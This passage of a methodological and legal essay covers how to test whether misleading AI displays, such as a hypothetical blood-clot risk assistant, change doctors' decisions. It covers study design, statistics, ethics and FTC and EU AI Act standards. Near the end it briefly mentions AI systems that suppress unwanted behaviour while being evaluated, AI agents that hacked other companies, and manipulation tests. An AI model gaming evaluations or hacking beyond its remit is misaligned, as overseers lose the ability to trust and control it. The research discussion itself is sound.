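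Case reports also require someone to notice that AI played a part. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin had 50 practitioners of causal inference analyse data with an AI agent and recommend whether to continue a policy. At four points in the analysis, a coin flip decided which of two defensible options the agent would favour. Participants chose that option 86% of the time. When they later explained their choices, 77% repeated the agent's arguments, but only 15% mentioned the agent. The options were all reasonable, so nobody was misled about the evidence. But if the decisions had been bad, an investigator who asked participants to explain them would seldom have heard that AI was involved.

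### When a rollout supplies the comparison

Ordinary changes to a product can sometimes provide the comparison that logs and case reports lack. Suppose the maker of the clot assistant discovers that it shows 40% for patients whose risk is 15%, and corrects the figure at some hospitals in March and at the rest in June. Between February and April, the scanning rate for these patients falls from 60% to 50% at the hospitals that have the correction and from 58% to 55% at those still waiting for it. The estimated effect of the correction is the difference between the two changes:

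(50 − 60) − (55 − 58) = −7 percentage points.

The wrong figure had therefore been raising the scanning rate by about 7 points. Subtracting the change at the waiting hospitals removes the effect of anything that influenced all the hospitals, such as a new national guideline or the end of winter. Economists call this method difference-in-differences.

This comparison works only if scanning rates at the two sets of hospitals would otherwise have changed by the same amount. Researchers can check whether the rates moved together in the months before March, though that doesn't guarantee they would have kept doing so. The order of the rollout also matters. If the company first corrected the figure at hospitals that had complained about too many scans, those hospitals might already have been telling their doctors to order fewer. Choosing the order at random would remove this problem and take the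 company little effort. But with only a handful of hospitals, one unusual department could still distort the result, no matter how many patients it treats.

The update must also change only the evidence. If it corrects the figure and rewrites the recommendation, researchers cannot tell how much of the 7 points came from each change. Comparing decisions before and after an assistant is first introduced shows even less about the effect of misleading evidence, because the entire product is new. Small corrections are more useful, such as repairing links that pointed to the wrong page or restoring test results that a summary had left out. Companies make such corrections regularly, but outside researchers can use them only if they know the date of each change and can see what users decided before and after it.

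A cut-off in the software can serve the same purpose. In the MIT Solve experiment, a proposal passed a criterion if GPT-4 gave it a score of at least 75%. Proposals that score 74% and 76% are probably about equally good, yet they get opposite verdicts. If evaluators see the verdict but not the score, a difference in how they treat the two groups shows the effect of the verdict. The experiment's 48 proposals would be far too few for this, but the programme receives more than 2,000 applications a year. Likewise, if the clot assistant displayed its figure in red above 25%, researchers could compare doctors' decisions for patients at 24% and 26% to see the effect of the colour, though only for patients near the cut-off.

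## How to design a study that can support the claim

A researcher who can't wait for a company to correct its software can make both versions of the display and randomly assign each doctor to one. For the clot assistant, she would test whether emergency doctors order more scans when the screen shows 40% for patients whose evidence supports 15%. She would use the written records of past patients so that nobody's treatment depended on a false figure.

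### Six groups of doctors

Four of the groups each get one combination of a figure, either the misleading 40% or the faithful 15%, and a recommendation, either to scan or not to scan. If a missed clot is three times as bad as a needless scan, doctors should scan only when the chance of a clot is above 25%, so the right recommendation for these patients is not to scan. The other two groups get the wrong recommendation without a figure. One of them also gets an explanation that contains no information about the patient, such as "This recommendation takes the patient's full record into account". The scanning rates in the table are invented.

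| Group | Figure shown | Recommendation | Scanning rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15% | Don't scan | 20% |
| B | 40% | Don't scan | 24% |
| C | 15% | Scan | 30% |
| D | 40% | Scan | 36% |
| E | None | Scan | 33% |
| F | None, but an empty explanation | Scan | 34% |

Each question about the display needs its own pair of groups.

| Question | Comparison | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Does the false figure lead more doctors to follow wrong advice? | D − C | 6 points |
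| Does the false figure lead more doctors to reject right advice? | B − A | 4 points |
| Does wrong advice change decisions when the figure is accurate? | C − A | 10 points |
| Is the false figure worse than no figure? | D − E | 3 points |
| Does an explanation without content change decisions? | F − E | 1 point |

A study with only groups A and D would find a difference of 16 points. The researchers might attribute all of it to the false figure, even though the recommendation caused 10 of the points. The choice of comparison also depends on which change the company can make. When the advice is wrong, correcting the figure would lower the scanning rate by 6 points, but removing it would lower the rate by only 3, because doctors would not see an accurate figure that might make them doubt the advice.

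Doctors in groups B and C see screens that seem to contradict themselves, with 40% beside advice not to scan or 15% beside advice to scan. The study should measure the effect of this contradiction in group C, since a faithful figure can help doctors recognize and reject bad advice. The screen in group B could occur only if separate parts of the software produced the figure and the recommendation. If the real product can't produce that screen, the researchers can drop the group.

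The empty explanation is a placebo, which matters because an explanation can change how people work regardless of its content. In *On the Importance of Application-Grounded Experimental Design for Evaluating Explainable ML Methods*, Amarasinghe, Rodolfa and colleagues (2024) had three professional fraud analysts review real past orders from an online shop. The analysts saw a model's risk score either alone, with an explanation from one of three standard methods, or with a placebo. One placebo listed features picked at random, and the other listed irrelevant details such as the last two digits of the customer's internet address.

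The researchers found no reliable difference in decision quality among the score alone, the real explanations and the placebos. Analysts took 51 seconds per order with the score alone, 58 to 67 seconds with real explanations and 56 to 62 seconds with placebos, so much of the slowdown may have come from having more to read. But the analysts saw the placebos last, when they may already have learned to skip explanations. Assigning each doctor to a single group avoids this problem.

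### Making the displays differ in one respect

The screens in groups C and D should be identical except for the figure. A program can list every difference between the two versions, and clinicians who don't know the study's purpose can rate each version for clarity and plausibility. It is easy to introduce a second difference by accident. In Dusunceli Atman and colleagues' experiment, a sentence of interpretation changed along with the risk figure.

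Isolating the effect of a fault is harder when the fault is a false summary or explanation, because changing a fact often changes the length or tone of the text too. Researchers can write several pairs of accurate and false texts for the same fault. If the effect appears with all of them, the wording of any one pair is unlikely to have caused it.

The researchers also have to establish that the evidence supports 15%. For the clot study, they could use the share of past patients with the same findings who turned out to have a clot. Where no such record exists, they can ask experts who have not seen the assistant's output. For example, in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026), three automotive experts decided whether each used car's asking price was reasonable, and 240 members of the public then judged the same prices with advice from GPT-5.1.

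All of these participants saw the model's overall verdict. Some also saw two separate verdicts, one based only on the photographs and one based only on the technical specifications. Mishra and colleagues chose the cars so that the overall verdict was right exactly 75% of the time, whether or not the two separate verdicts agreed. Agreement was therefore no sign of accuracy, yet people followed the overall verdict more often when they could see that the other two agreed. A difference in the quality of the advice can't explain this result. In a real product, agreement might well be a sign of accuracy, and relying on it would then be more sensible.

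A study should also check whether doctors saw the figure. Asking them during the study would draw attention to it, so the researchers should ask after the last decision, or ask a small separate group after each patient.

### The choice and its costs

For each patient, the doctor decides whether to order a scan. The instructions state that doctors lose 1 point for a scan that finds nothing and 3 points for a missed clot, and that each lost point reduces their payment. Every doctor also gets the patient's record and a chart of how often past patients with each combination of findings had a clot. A doctor who uses both can work out the 15% without the assistant.

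Hullman and colleagues found 39 studies from 2018 to 2021 that called people's decisions flawed. Only 10 gave participants enough information to identify the best choice, 7 in every condition and 3 in only some. Another 25 did not, and 4 described their instructions too vaguely to tell. Only 7 of the 39 consistently scored decisions by the same rule that determined participants' pay, and 14 paid everyone a flat fee.

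Paying doctors by one rule and scoring them by another could hide the effect of the clot assistant's false figure. Suppose doctors earn the same amount for every correct decision, while the researchers count a missed clot as three times as bad as a needless scan. A doctor who wants to earn as much as possible should scan only when a clot is more likely than not. She wouldn't scan at either the false 15% or the true 40%, so the false figure wouldn't change her decision. The researchers would also mark her down for not scanning patients whose true risk was 40%, even though she had followed the payment rule.

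Some researchers don't specify penalties for wrong decisions because real decisions rarely come with a scoring rule. Jessica Hullman argues that omitting them doesn't make an experiment more realistic, because people's goals and beliefs in an experiment differ from those they have in ordinary life. Participants make different assumptions about what is missing, and the researchers can't tell these differences from errors of judgement.

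Random assignment is enough to show that a display changed decisions, but a study must also state costs to show that the decisions got worse. In the clot study, each extra scan of a patient at 15% loses 0.40 points on average. The 6-percentage-point difference between groups C and D is therefore a decision loss of 0.06 × 0.40, or 0.024 points per patient. If the doctors' pay is based on average costs like this one, it won't depend on luck.

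Measuring accuracy can give a different result from measuring the cost of mistakes. When the fraud analysts got the model's risk score, their accuracy rose from 76.6% to 82.2%, but the revenue lost to mistakes fell only from 9.5% to 8.9% of what perfect decisions would have earned. The analysts blocked fewer legitimate orders but caught about the same share of fraudulent ones, and a missed fraud costs the shop much more than a blocked legitimate order.

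### Right and wrong advice

Researchers often report how often people agreed with an AI system, but this rate can't show whether people followed the advice when they should have. Suppose an assistant chooses between two options and is right for 75% of patients. Doctors who follow 80% of its right advice and 40% of its wrong advice agree with it 70% of the time, and so do doctors who follow 70% of both. But the first group is right for 75% of patients, and the second for only 60%.

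The used-car experiment shows what the separate figures can add. The table compares participants who saw only the overall verdict with those who also saw the two separate verdicts and an explanation for each.

| | Overall verdict only | With separate verdicts and explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI, all cars | 64.9% | 74.1% |
| Followed right advice | 67.8% | 77.4% |
| Followed wrong advice | 56.2% | 64.6% |
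| Made the correct decision | 61.8% | 66.9% |

Participants followed right advice more often by 9.6 points and wrong advice more often by 8.4 points. Their accuracy rose by about 5 points because three-quarters of the advice was right, so the rise does not show that their judgement improved. With the same changes in behaviour, accuracy would have fallen if the AI had been right less than about 47% of the time. If following wrong advice were three times as harmful as rejecting right advice, these changes would do more harm than good whenever the AI was right less than about 72% of the time, which is just below its actual accuracy.

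The 8.4-point rise is uncertain because each participant saw only four cars with wrong advice. A study large enough to detect a change in overall accuracy may therefore be far too small to detect one in overreliance. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) notes that researchers often measure reliance on good and bad outputs separately, and the sample size should then depend on the number of cases of each kind.

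Even the separate rates don't reveal whether the advice changed anyone's mind, since a doctor might have ordered the scan anyway. One solution is to ask for an answer both before and after the advice, as 20 of the 22 studies reviewed in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* did. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) gives two measures for this design:

relative AI reliance = wrong first answers changed to match right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

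relative self-reliance = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice.

However, asking twice changes the task. A doctor who has already committed to an answer may be reluctant to change it. In a real emergency department, she may see the assistant's figure before she has formed a view.

*Beyond AI advice* (2026) describes a way to ask people only once, using a group without AI to estimate what they would have chosen without advice. Suppose 25% of doctors without the assistant would scan a certain patient. Wrong advice to scan could change the decisions of the other 75%. In group D, 36% scan, so the advice changed the decisions of 11 of those 75, or about 15%. In group C, 30% scan, so it changed the decisions of 5 of the 75, or about 7%. The false figure roughly doubled the acceptance of wrong advice.

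The paper's method sets the acceptance rate to zero for any case where people moved away from the advice. Random variation would then produce a positive average even if the advice had no effect, so the clot study should keep the negative values.

### Which doctors and which patients

The participants should be emergency doctors, because they make this decision at work. Novices took part in 20 of the 22 studies of reliance, and the results may not apply to doctors, who know what a negative D-dimer means. In *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies*, Pičulin, Petek and colleagues (2025) report the same weakness across 607 papers on explainable AI that included user studies. In most of the studies, the participants and settings bore little resemblance to those the method was meant for. Most also lacked a baseline or placebo explanations, did not discuss their limitations,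 and were not reproducible.

Doctors should see the assistant fail about as often as it does in practice. In the clot study, each doctor could judge 32 patients, including 8 target patients whose screens differ between groups. The researchers would add errors to the other 24 as needed, so that every doctor in groups A to D sees a total of 8 false figures and 8 wrong recommendations. This keeps doctors in one group from becoming more suspicious because they have seen more mistakes. It also lets the researchers truthfully tell all of these doctors that the figure and the recommendation are each right for three patients in four.

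A study with a realistic error rate may have few error cases to learn from. Amarasinghe and colleagues used the actual fraud rate of 15% and found no benefit from explanations. An earlier study with the same fraud analysts, by a team that included four of the same researchers, made half of the orders fraudulent and concluded that explanations improved accuracy. The later study also changed the scoring rule and let analysts pass doubtful orders to a senior colleague, so it isn't clear which change mattered most.

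At a 15% fraud rate, the 500 orders in each condition would have included only about 75 frauds. Analysts caught 49% of frauds with the score alone and 38% to 41% with real explanations. With so few frauds, chance could easily produce a gap that size, but the experiment also can't rule out that explanations made analysts miss more fraud.

Doctors also need their usual opportunities to catch a mistake. They should be able to open the full record and any cited study, and software can log whether they do. They should face the time limits and interruptions of an ordinary shift. The used-car experiment made participants spend at least 20 seconds on each car, which ensures some attention but may make people read more carefully than they otherwise would. If emergency doctors can normally consult a senior colleague, the study should offer that option at a stated cost, though the researchers would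 then have to recalculate when scanning is the best choice.

### How many decisions

Suppose the researchers want to be able to detect a rise in scanning from 30% in group C to 36% in group D. They accept a 5% risk of finding a difference when there is none, and they want an 80% chance of detecting a rise of this size, which statisticians call 80% power. If every decision were independent, each group would need

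n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.30 × 0.70 + 0.36 × 0.64) ÷ 0.06² ≈ 960 decisions.

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% power. The number of decisions needed depends heavily on the size of the effect. To detect a rise from 50% to 70%, for example, each group would need only about 90 decisions.

Decisions by the same doctor are not independent, because some doctors order more scans than others. If each doctor judges m target patients and the correlation between one doctor's decisions is r, the researchers must multiply the number of decisions needed by 1 + (m − 1) × r. With 8 patients and a correlation of 0.1, this factor is 1.7, so each group needs about 1,630 decisions from 204 doctors. The table shows other possibilities with the same correlation.

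| Target patients per doctor | Decisions per group | Doctors per group |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 960 | 960 |
| 2 | 1,056 | 528 |
| 8 | 1,632 | 204 |
| 16 | 2,400 | 150 |
| 32 | 3,936 | 123 |

Each added patient reduces the number of doctors needed by less than the one before, and each group would need at least 96 doctors however many patients were added. Six groups of 204 would take 1,224 doctors, far more than any of the clinician experiments recruited. Researchers who can't recruit that many could start with groups C and D, which need 408 doctors in total and are enough to address the main question.

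The correlation of 0.1 is a guess that a pilot study should check. In the used-car experiment, people hardly differed in overall accuracy. But half of those cars were overpriced, so someone who always answered "overpriced" would have been right half the time. The clot study's target patients all call for the same choice, so a doctor who tends to order scans will be wrong about most of them. If the correlation were 0.3, each group would need 372 doctors.

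Patients also vary, and recruiting more doctors doesn't solve that problem. Suppose the false figure raises scanning by 6 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12 points between patients. If all the doctors saw the same 8 target patients, those 8 might be unusually easy or hard to get wrong, and the study would have only about 24% power to detect an average effect across similar patients. Drawing each doctor's 8 patients at random from a pool of 64 would raise power to about 63%, and also doubling the number of doctors would restore it to 80%.

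*Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (2023) reviews 220 papers published between 2012 and July 2022 and criticises user studies for not justifying their sample sizes and for generalising their results without justification. A short calculation like the one above would justify the sample size, and sampling many patients would help justify generalising the results.

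### Analysing the results

The researchers should preregister the study, which means publishing their plan before they collect any data. The plan should name the main comparison, here D − C, and state the sample size, the analysis and the rules for excluding participants. Otherwise, the researchers could try several comparisons and report the one that looked best.

Preregistering a test shows that researchers didn't choose it after seeing the result, but it doesn't make weak evidence strong. Mishra and colleagues predicted that explanations would improve decisions, so they registered a one-sided test, which looks only for improvement, and obtained p = 0.025. A test for a change in either direction would have given about 0.05, so the evidence for the effect is modest.

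Exclusions can also undo some of the benefit of random assignment. The used-car experiment excluded 12 people who twice failed a comprehension check, and the check had an extra question for people who would see the separate verdicts. The extra question probably mattered little with so few exclusions, but in a study that excluded many people, a harder check in one group could leave that group with more attentive participants.

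A suitable analysis treats both doctors and patients as samples from larger populations. For doctor i and patient j in groups C and D, the model could be

log-odds of a scan = a + (b + wⱼ) × M + uᵢ + vⱼ,

where M is 1 if the doctor saw 40% and 0 if she saw 15%. The term uᵢ is the doctor's general tendency to order scans, vⱼ is how much the patient seems to need one, b is the average effect of the false figure, and wⱼ is how far its effect on this patient differs from that average. Groups A and B would add terms for the recommendation.

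Cases can differ greatly in difficulty. In the used-car experiment, the standard deviation between cars was 0.93 on the log-odds scale. If people were correct about a typical car 65% of the time, they would be correct about 42% of the time for a car one standard deviation harder and 82% of the time for a car one standard deviation easier. The analysis allowed for these differences, but it had no equivalent of wⱼ, so it assumed that each display had the same effect for every car. The results may therefore be less certain for new cars than the published intervals suggest.

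#### Why the effect occurred

Researchers often want to know how a display changed decisions, and they can use mediation analysis to study this. For example, they might ask doctors afterwards how likely they thought a clot was. If doctors who saw the 40% figure gave higher estimates, and doctors with higher estimates ordered more scans, this would suggest, but not prove, that the figure changed decisions by changing beliefs.

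But the researchers randomised only the figure, so doctors' beliefs could still vary for other reasons. A cautious doctor may give higher estimates and order more scans, whatever the screen shows. A doctor who has just ordered a scan may raise her estimate to justify it. In either case, belief and scanning would be correlated even if the figure had affected scanning in some other way, such as by making doctors worry about being blamed for ignoring it.

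A better test would randomise something that changes what doctors believe. The researchers could show half of the doctors in each group a reliable second estimate of 15% just before they decide. If the false figure raises scanning by 6 points among doctors who don't see the second estimate but has no effect among those who do, it is more plausible that the figure works by changing belief. This would not be conclusive, because a second estimate might also reassure a doctor who was worried about blame.

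#### When the study finds no difference

Suppose group D's scanning rate is 1 point higher than group C's, with a 95% confidence interval from −3 to 5 points. The difference is not statistically significant, but an effect of 4 points is still quite possible. In the used-car experiment, accuracy was 2.2 points higher when people saw the separate verdicts, but the difference was not significant. The reported variation between people implies an interval from about −0.7 to 5.1 points. The experiment had 80% power only for effects of 3.7 points or more, and Mishra and colleagues rightly do not treat smaller differences as evidence of no effect.

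To support a claim of no meaningful effect, researchers need an equivalence test. They first set a margin based on the smallest effect that would matter. They can claim equivalence if the whole 90% confidence interval lies within that margin. In the example, the interval runs from about −2.5 to 4.5 points, so the result supports "no effect as large as 6 points" but not "no effect as large as 3 points".

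Researchers can use the largest loss a hospital would accept to help set the margin. If that loss is 0.012 points per patient, the margin is 0.012 ÷ 0.40, or 3 percentage points. With the same assumptions as before and a true effect of zero, the study needs about 212 doctors per group for an 80% chance of success with a margin of 6 percentage points, and about 850 per group with a margin of 3. The researchers should set the margin in the preregistered plan, because a margin chosen afterwards could be just wide enough to fit the result.

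### Deceiving participants

Researchers can't tell doctors in advance which figures are false, but they can truthfully say that the assistant makes mistakes, that they will explain the study's full purpose at the end, and that doctors can then withdraw their answers. The warning about mistakes may make doctors more careful and so reduce the effect, but the comparison remains fair because every group receives it.

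Google DeepMind's manipulation experiment is an example of an approved protocol. A company ethics committee chaired by independent academics supervised it. Akbulut and colleagues considered it indefensible to cause participants real harm, so they designed the tasks around fictitious funds, supplements and non-profits to keep any apparent harm minor. At the end, every participant had to watch a video, read an explanation and take a quiz to check that they had understood it.

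The researchers also stopped participants from leaving the browser window, because a search could have revealed that the non-profits were invented. But people can normally look things up, and this rule took that check away. The clot study doesn't need the rule, because the patients' records and the cited research are real, so a doctor who looks something up will find accurate information.

Debriefing matters more for doctors than for people choosing an imaginary supplement. A junior doctor might leave the study wrongly believing that the findings she saw mean a 40% risk, and apply that figure to her next patient. The researchers should show each doctor the correct figure beside every false one she saw and explain the difference. They could then ask her to estimate the risk for a new patient with similar findings. If doctors who had seen 40% still gave higher estimates than those who hadn't,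 the debriefing would have failed, and the researchers should correct them again. They should also keep each doctor's results from her employer.

An ethics committee would be unlikely to approve showing doctors false figures about patients they are treating. Correcting an existing fault at different hospitals at different times would provide evidence from real care without deceiving anyone. But once the company knows a fault is dangerous, it can hardly delay the correction at some hospitals just to allow a comparison.

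### The least evidence each claim needs

| Claim | Minimum evidence |
|---|---|
| The display is misleading | A comparison of the display with the evidence it claims to represent |
| The display changes what people believe | Random assignment to the misleading or faithful display, and a measure of belief |
| The display changes what people choose | The same random assignment with an identical recommendation, and a record of each person's choice |
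| The display increases overreliance | The same comparison, limited to cases with wrong advice |
| The display makes decisions worse | Costs that participants knew in advance, and scoring by the same costs |
| The content of an explanation matters, not just its presence | An additional group with an empty explanation |
| The display works by changing beliefs | A second random assignment that changes or fixes beliefs |
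| The display has no meaningful effect | A margin set in advance, and a 90% confidence interval entirely within it |
| The result applies to emergency doctors and similar patients | A sample of practising emergency doctors, many different patients, and an analysis that allows for variation in both |
| The display changes decisions in hospitals | A randomised comparison during real care, such as a staggered correction in random order |

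## What law and safety assessment accept as proof

The best reply to the demand for human studies is that, for some purposes, proof that a display is misleading is enough. A hospital that discovers the false 40% shouldn't wait for a study of 408 doctors before asking the company to correct it, because the assistant is meant to report a patient's risk and is reporting the wrong one.

### Wronging people and harming them

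Suppose the company earns money from each scan and inflates the figure on purpose. A doctor who distrusts the assistant ignores the 40% and makes the right choice. No patient is worse off, but the company has still tried to get around her judgement, and she has good reason to complain. Akbulut and colleagues call this process harm. In their account, manipulation always causes process harm, because it fails to respect a person's ability to think a decision through. Outcome harm occurs only if the attempt changes what the person believes or does in a way that goes against their interests.

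An investigator could prove process harm from the screen, the patient's record and the company's internal messages, without studying any doctors. But this argument covers only some false figures, because Akbulut and colleagues define manipulation as deliberate, and most false figures are probably mistakes. A company that doesn't know its figures are wrong hasn't manipulated anyone, but if it keeps showing them after reading an audit that identifies the errors, it is doing so deliberately.

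Process harm also gives little help in deciding which fault to fix first. Most people would want a false clot figure corrected before a wrong date for a football trophy, because a doctor might act on the clot figure. Even someone who thinks misleading people is wrong in itself needs a rough idea of the likely effects to rank the faults.

### The US test for deception

The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforces the law against deceptive business practices. Under its policy statement on deception (FTC, 1983), a practice is deceptive if it is likely to mislead a consumer who is acting reasonably, and if the misleading point is material, meaning that it is likely to affect what the consumer chooses or does. The FTC doesn't have to prove that the practice deceived anyone. It restated this test in a 2016 enforcement policy (FTC, 2016).

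The FTC reasons that consumers would probably have chosen differently without a material falsehood, and it treats this as an injury. But it often presumes this effect on decisions instead of measuring it, for example when a company makes an explicit claim or the subject is health or safety. The company can offer evidence against the presumption. The FTC also takes consumers' preferences as given, so it doesn't have to show a decision loss, meaning that their other choice would have been better.

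The 40% on the screen is an explicit claim about health, so an investigator would mainly need to compare it with the evidence. The FTC judges claims aimed at doctors by what doctors know. That standard might excuse an error that any doctor would spot, but doctors can't easily check a probability. The claim also doesn't have to concern a purchase. The FTC once brought a complaint against Volkswagen over inaccurate instructions for installing oil filters. It is less clear whether each output of an AI system counts as a claim by the company that sells it. The case would be simpler if the company had advertised its figures as accurate.

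An omission may need more evidence. If the assistant's summary leaves out a negative D-dimer, the investigator might have to show that doctors expect such a summary to include it. The FTC dismissed a complaint about craft goods sold in Alaska because nobody had shown that buyers assumed native Alaskans had made them by hand. Such evidence can come from a survey or a copy test, in which people look at an advertisement and report what they take it to mean. For the clot assistant, researchers could show doctors the summary and ask whether the patient has had a negative D-dimer. This would test what doctors believe without recording whether they order a scan.

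The FTC notes that reasonable people may read only a headline, and that fine print and routine disclaimers may not correct a false impression. Linking to an accurate source might therefore not be a defence for a false AI summary, especially since few people open the links.

The FTC also treats an advertisement as deceptive if the advertiser has no reasonable basis for an objective claim. If a company advertises that its assistant improves doctors' decisions, an audit of the assistant's figures would hardly be enough. The company would need a study of doctors' decisions when they use the assistant, and critics could ask to see it.

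### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's test is more demanding. Article 5(1)(a) of the AI Act prohibits AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to materially distort people's behaviour, "thereby causing them to take a decision that they would not have otherwise taken". The distortion can be the system's objective or only its effect, but it must cause significant harm or be reasonably likely to.

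Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, the ban applies only if all of these conditions hold and there is a plausible causal link between the technique, the changed behaviour and the harm. The deception need not be intentional. A system that merely hallucinates may fall outside the ban, particularly if the provider has warned users and added safeguards, and if the system isn't meant for or used in sensitive areas such as health. The clot assistant is a health tool, so it doesn't meet that last requirement, but this alone wouldn't make it illegal.

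The Commission interprets the article as requiring less proof of changed decisions than its wording might suggest. In the article, "reasonably likely" qualifies the harm but not the changed decision. The Commission borrows from EU consumer law, under which an authority need not prove that anyone's behaviour changed. The Commission asks for sufficient indications that the system is likely to distort behaviour or capable of doing so, based on scientific knowledge and any information about its real-world effects.

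A court could require more proof than the Commission's guidelines on prohibited AI practices do. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU Court of Justice can interpret the AI Act authoritatively (*Commission publishes the Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence (AI) practices*, 2025). The guidelines recommend reading the prohibitions narrowly, because fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

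In the clot case, experiments on clinicians would count as scientific knowledge. Junior radiology residents chose correctly much less often when they saw a wrong risk figure, and that result would be useful evidence. An experiment comparing doctors' choices when they saw the assistant's own true and false figures would be better. The article covers harm to other people, so harm to the patient counts even though the assistant misled the doctor.

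The outcome of a case could depend on whether the system overstates or understates a patient's risk, though an audit might give both errors the same score. Showing a 40% risk when the true figure is 15% may lead to a needless scan. One scan probably isn't a significant harm, although the Commission also considers how many people a system affects. Showing 15% when the true figure is 40% could leave a dangerous clot untreated.

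| | FTC's test | Article 5(1)(a), as the Commission reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Intent to mislead | Not required | Not required |
| Changed decisions | Likely effect, often presumed | Indications that an effect is likely or possible |
| Harm | A different choice is enough | Significant harm, actual or reasonably likely |
| Main evidence in the clot case | Comparison of the 40% with the patient's record | The same comparison, research on how such figures affect doctors, and evidence of serious risk to patients |

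#### Changes in 2026

Authorities have had little time to apply Article 5. Enforcement of the Act began on 2 August 2026, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026). According to the European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026), most member states consulted saw no need to change the list of prohibited practices and noted that there was little practical experience to judge it by.

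There seems to be no published decision under Article 5(1)(a) yet. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) describes an EU inquiry into OpenAI and Anthropic, but that inquiry is about AI agents that hacked other companies.

Lawmakers extended Article 5 in July. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) prohibits AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or intimate material without the depicted person's consent, from 2 December. A provider breaks these rules if it intends the system to produce such material, or if the system foreseeably and reproducibly does so without reasonable safeguards.

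Neither rule requires anyone to have made a different decision, so an authority can apply them by examining the system's outputs and safeguards. Lawmakers could write a similar rule for displays of medical risk, but they would have to decide how large an error is acceptable, because no model's risk estimates are perfect.

### What developers test before release

The AI Act also requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to address the risk of harmful manipulation, and a voluntary code of practice covers the same risk. Akbulut and colleagues point out that the code, like Article 5, defines harmful manipulation mainly by its outcomes. A count of manipulative phrases therefore isn't enough to show that a model is harmful in the code's sense.

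Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI have mentioned manipulation or related risks in public documents about their models, but there are no settled standards for testing manipulation. Google used human trials, and the manipulation results in its safety documents for Gemini 3 Pro came from the experiment with petitions, funds and supplements. The counts of manipulative cues appeared only in the later paper.

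Akbulut and colleagues argue that developers should measure both a model's manipulative behaviour and its effects on people. One reason to measure behaviour is that, before release, a developer can observe it more reliably than its effects on the public. Another would be that counting manipulative cues is a less expensive substitute for human trials, if those cues predicted the effects, but their own results don't support this. The first reason still holds, although pre-release tests can also miss unwanted behaviour. The Commission's examples of deceptive techniques include a system that detects when it is being evaluated and stops its unwanted behaviour until the evaluation ends.

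The human trials have a different limitation, because participants may have responded to honest arguments as well as manipulative ones. The researchers therefore call what they measured "persuasive efficacy." They also looked for effects well below the AI Act's threshold of significant harm, partly for ethical reasons and partly because small harms to many people can add up. A regulator would still have to judge whether a model that gets people to invest a small bonus could also do them significant harm.

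Both methods would probably miss the clot assistant's fault, because a false probability isn't one of the eight cues and a trial with invented supplements doesn't involve clots. The company's own software, rather than the underlying model, could have introduced the fault, so someone has to audit the finished product.

### The cost of waiting and the cost of guessing

Suppose the false figure appears for 1,000 patients a month, always with wrong advice, and raises scanning by 6 percentage points, as in the invented study. Over a year, doctors order 720 extra scans. Of these, 612 find nothing, and 108 find clots that the doctors would otherwise have missed. Since a missed clot is three times as bad as a needless scan, the net loss is

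612 − 3 × 108 = 288 points,

which is as bad as 288 needless scans. Even if there were only a one in ten chance that the figure had this effect, and otherwise it had none, the expected loss from waiting a year would be about 29 points. If the company can correct the figure in a week, it should do so without waiting for a trial.

Correcting the figure could make decisions worse if doctors are too reluctant to order scans. But the company can counter that reluctance without misinforming doctors by advising them to order scans at a lower level of risk.

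Acting on a guess does more harm when the remedy removes something useful. In Khanna and colleagues' experiment, explanations made wrong advice more harmful, but a company that removed them all for that reason would have lowered the medical students' average accuracy by about 3 points.

Warnings are cheap, so companies may be tempted to use them instead of corrections. Under the Commission's guidelines, providers get some credit for informing users of a system's limitations. The FTC is more sceptical of routine disclaimers, and the trial in which a general warning failed to help medical students supports its view. A company could therefore strengthen its legal position in the EU with a notice that makes no difference to doctors' decisions.

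### Which actions need which proof

The company can correct the clot figure just by comparing it with the evidence. If it has many faults to correct, it can start with those that are most likely to move a figure across a doctor's threshold and could do the most damage. A rough estimate is enough to set this order.

The same comparison justifies warning doctors, preferably about the specific fault, such as figures that are too high for patients who have had recent surgery. If the company wants to rely on the warning instead of correcting the figure, it should show in a trial that doctors who see the false figure with the warning decide as well as doctors who see the true figure. Removing the figure or redesigning the screen also calls for a trial against the existing version, unless the danger is too urgent to wait for one.

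An audit alone is enough to call the display misleading, but accusing the company of manipulating doctors also requires evidence that it misled them deliberately. Showing that the display harmed patients will usually require a randomised comparison, because individual cases are rarely as clear as that of the lawyers who cited invented court decisions.

Estimating the size of the harm takes the most evidence. The estimate of 288 points depends on how many patients had doctors who saw the false figure, how much it changed those doctors' decisions, and how bad each kind of mistake is. If a trial put the effect on scanning between 2 and 10 percentage points, the yearly loss could be anywhere from 96 to 480 points. The company would have good reason to correct the false figure at either end of that range, but a court setting compensation would need a narrower range.
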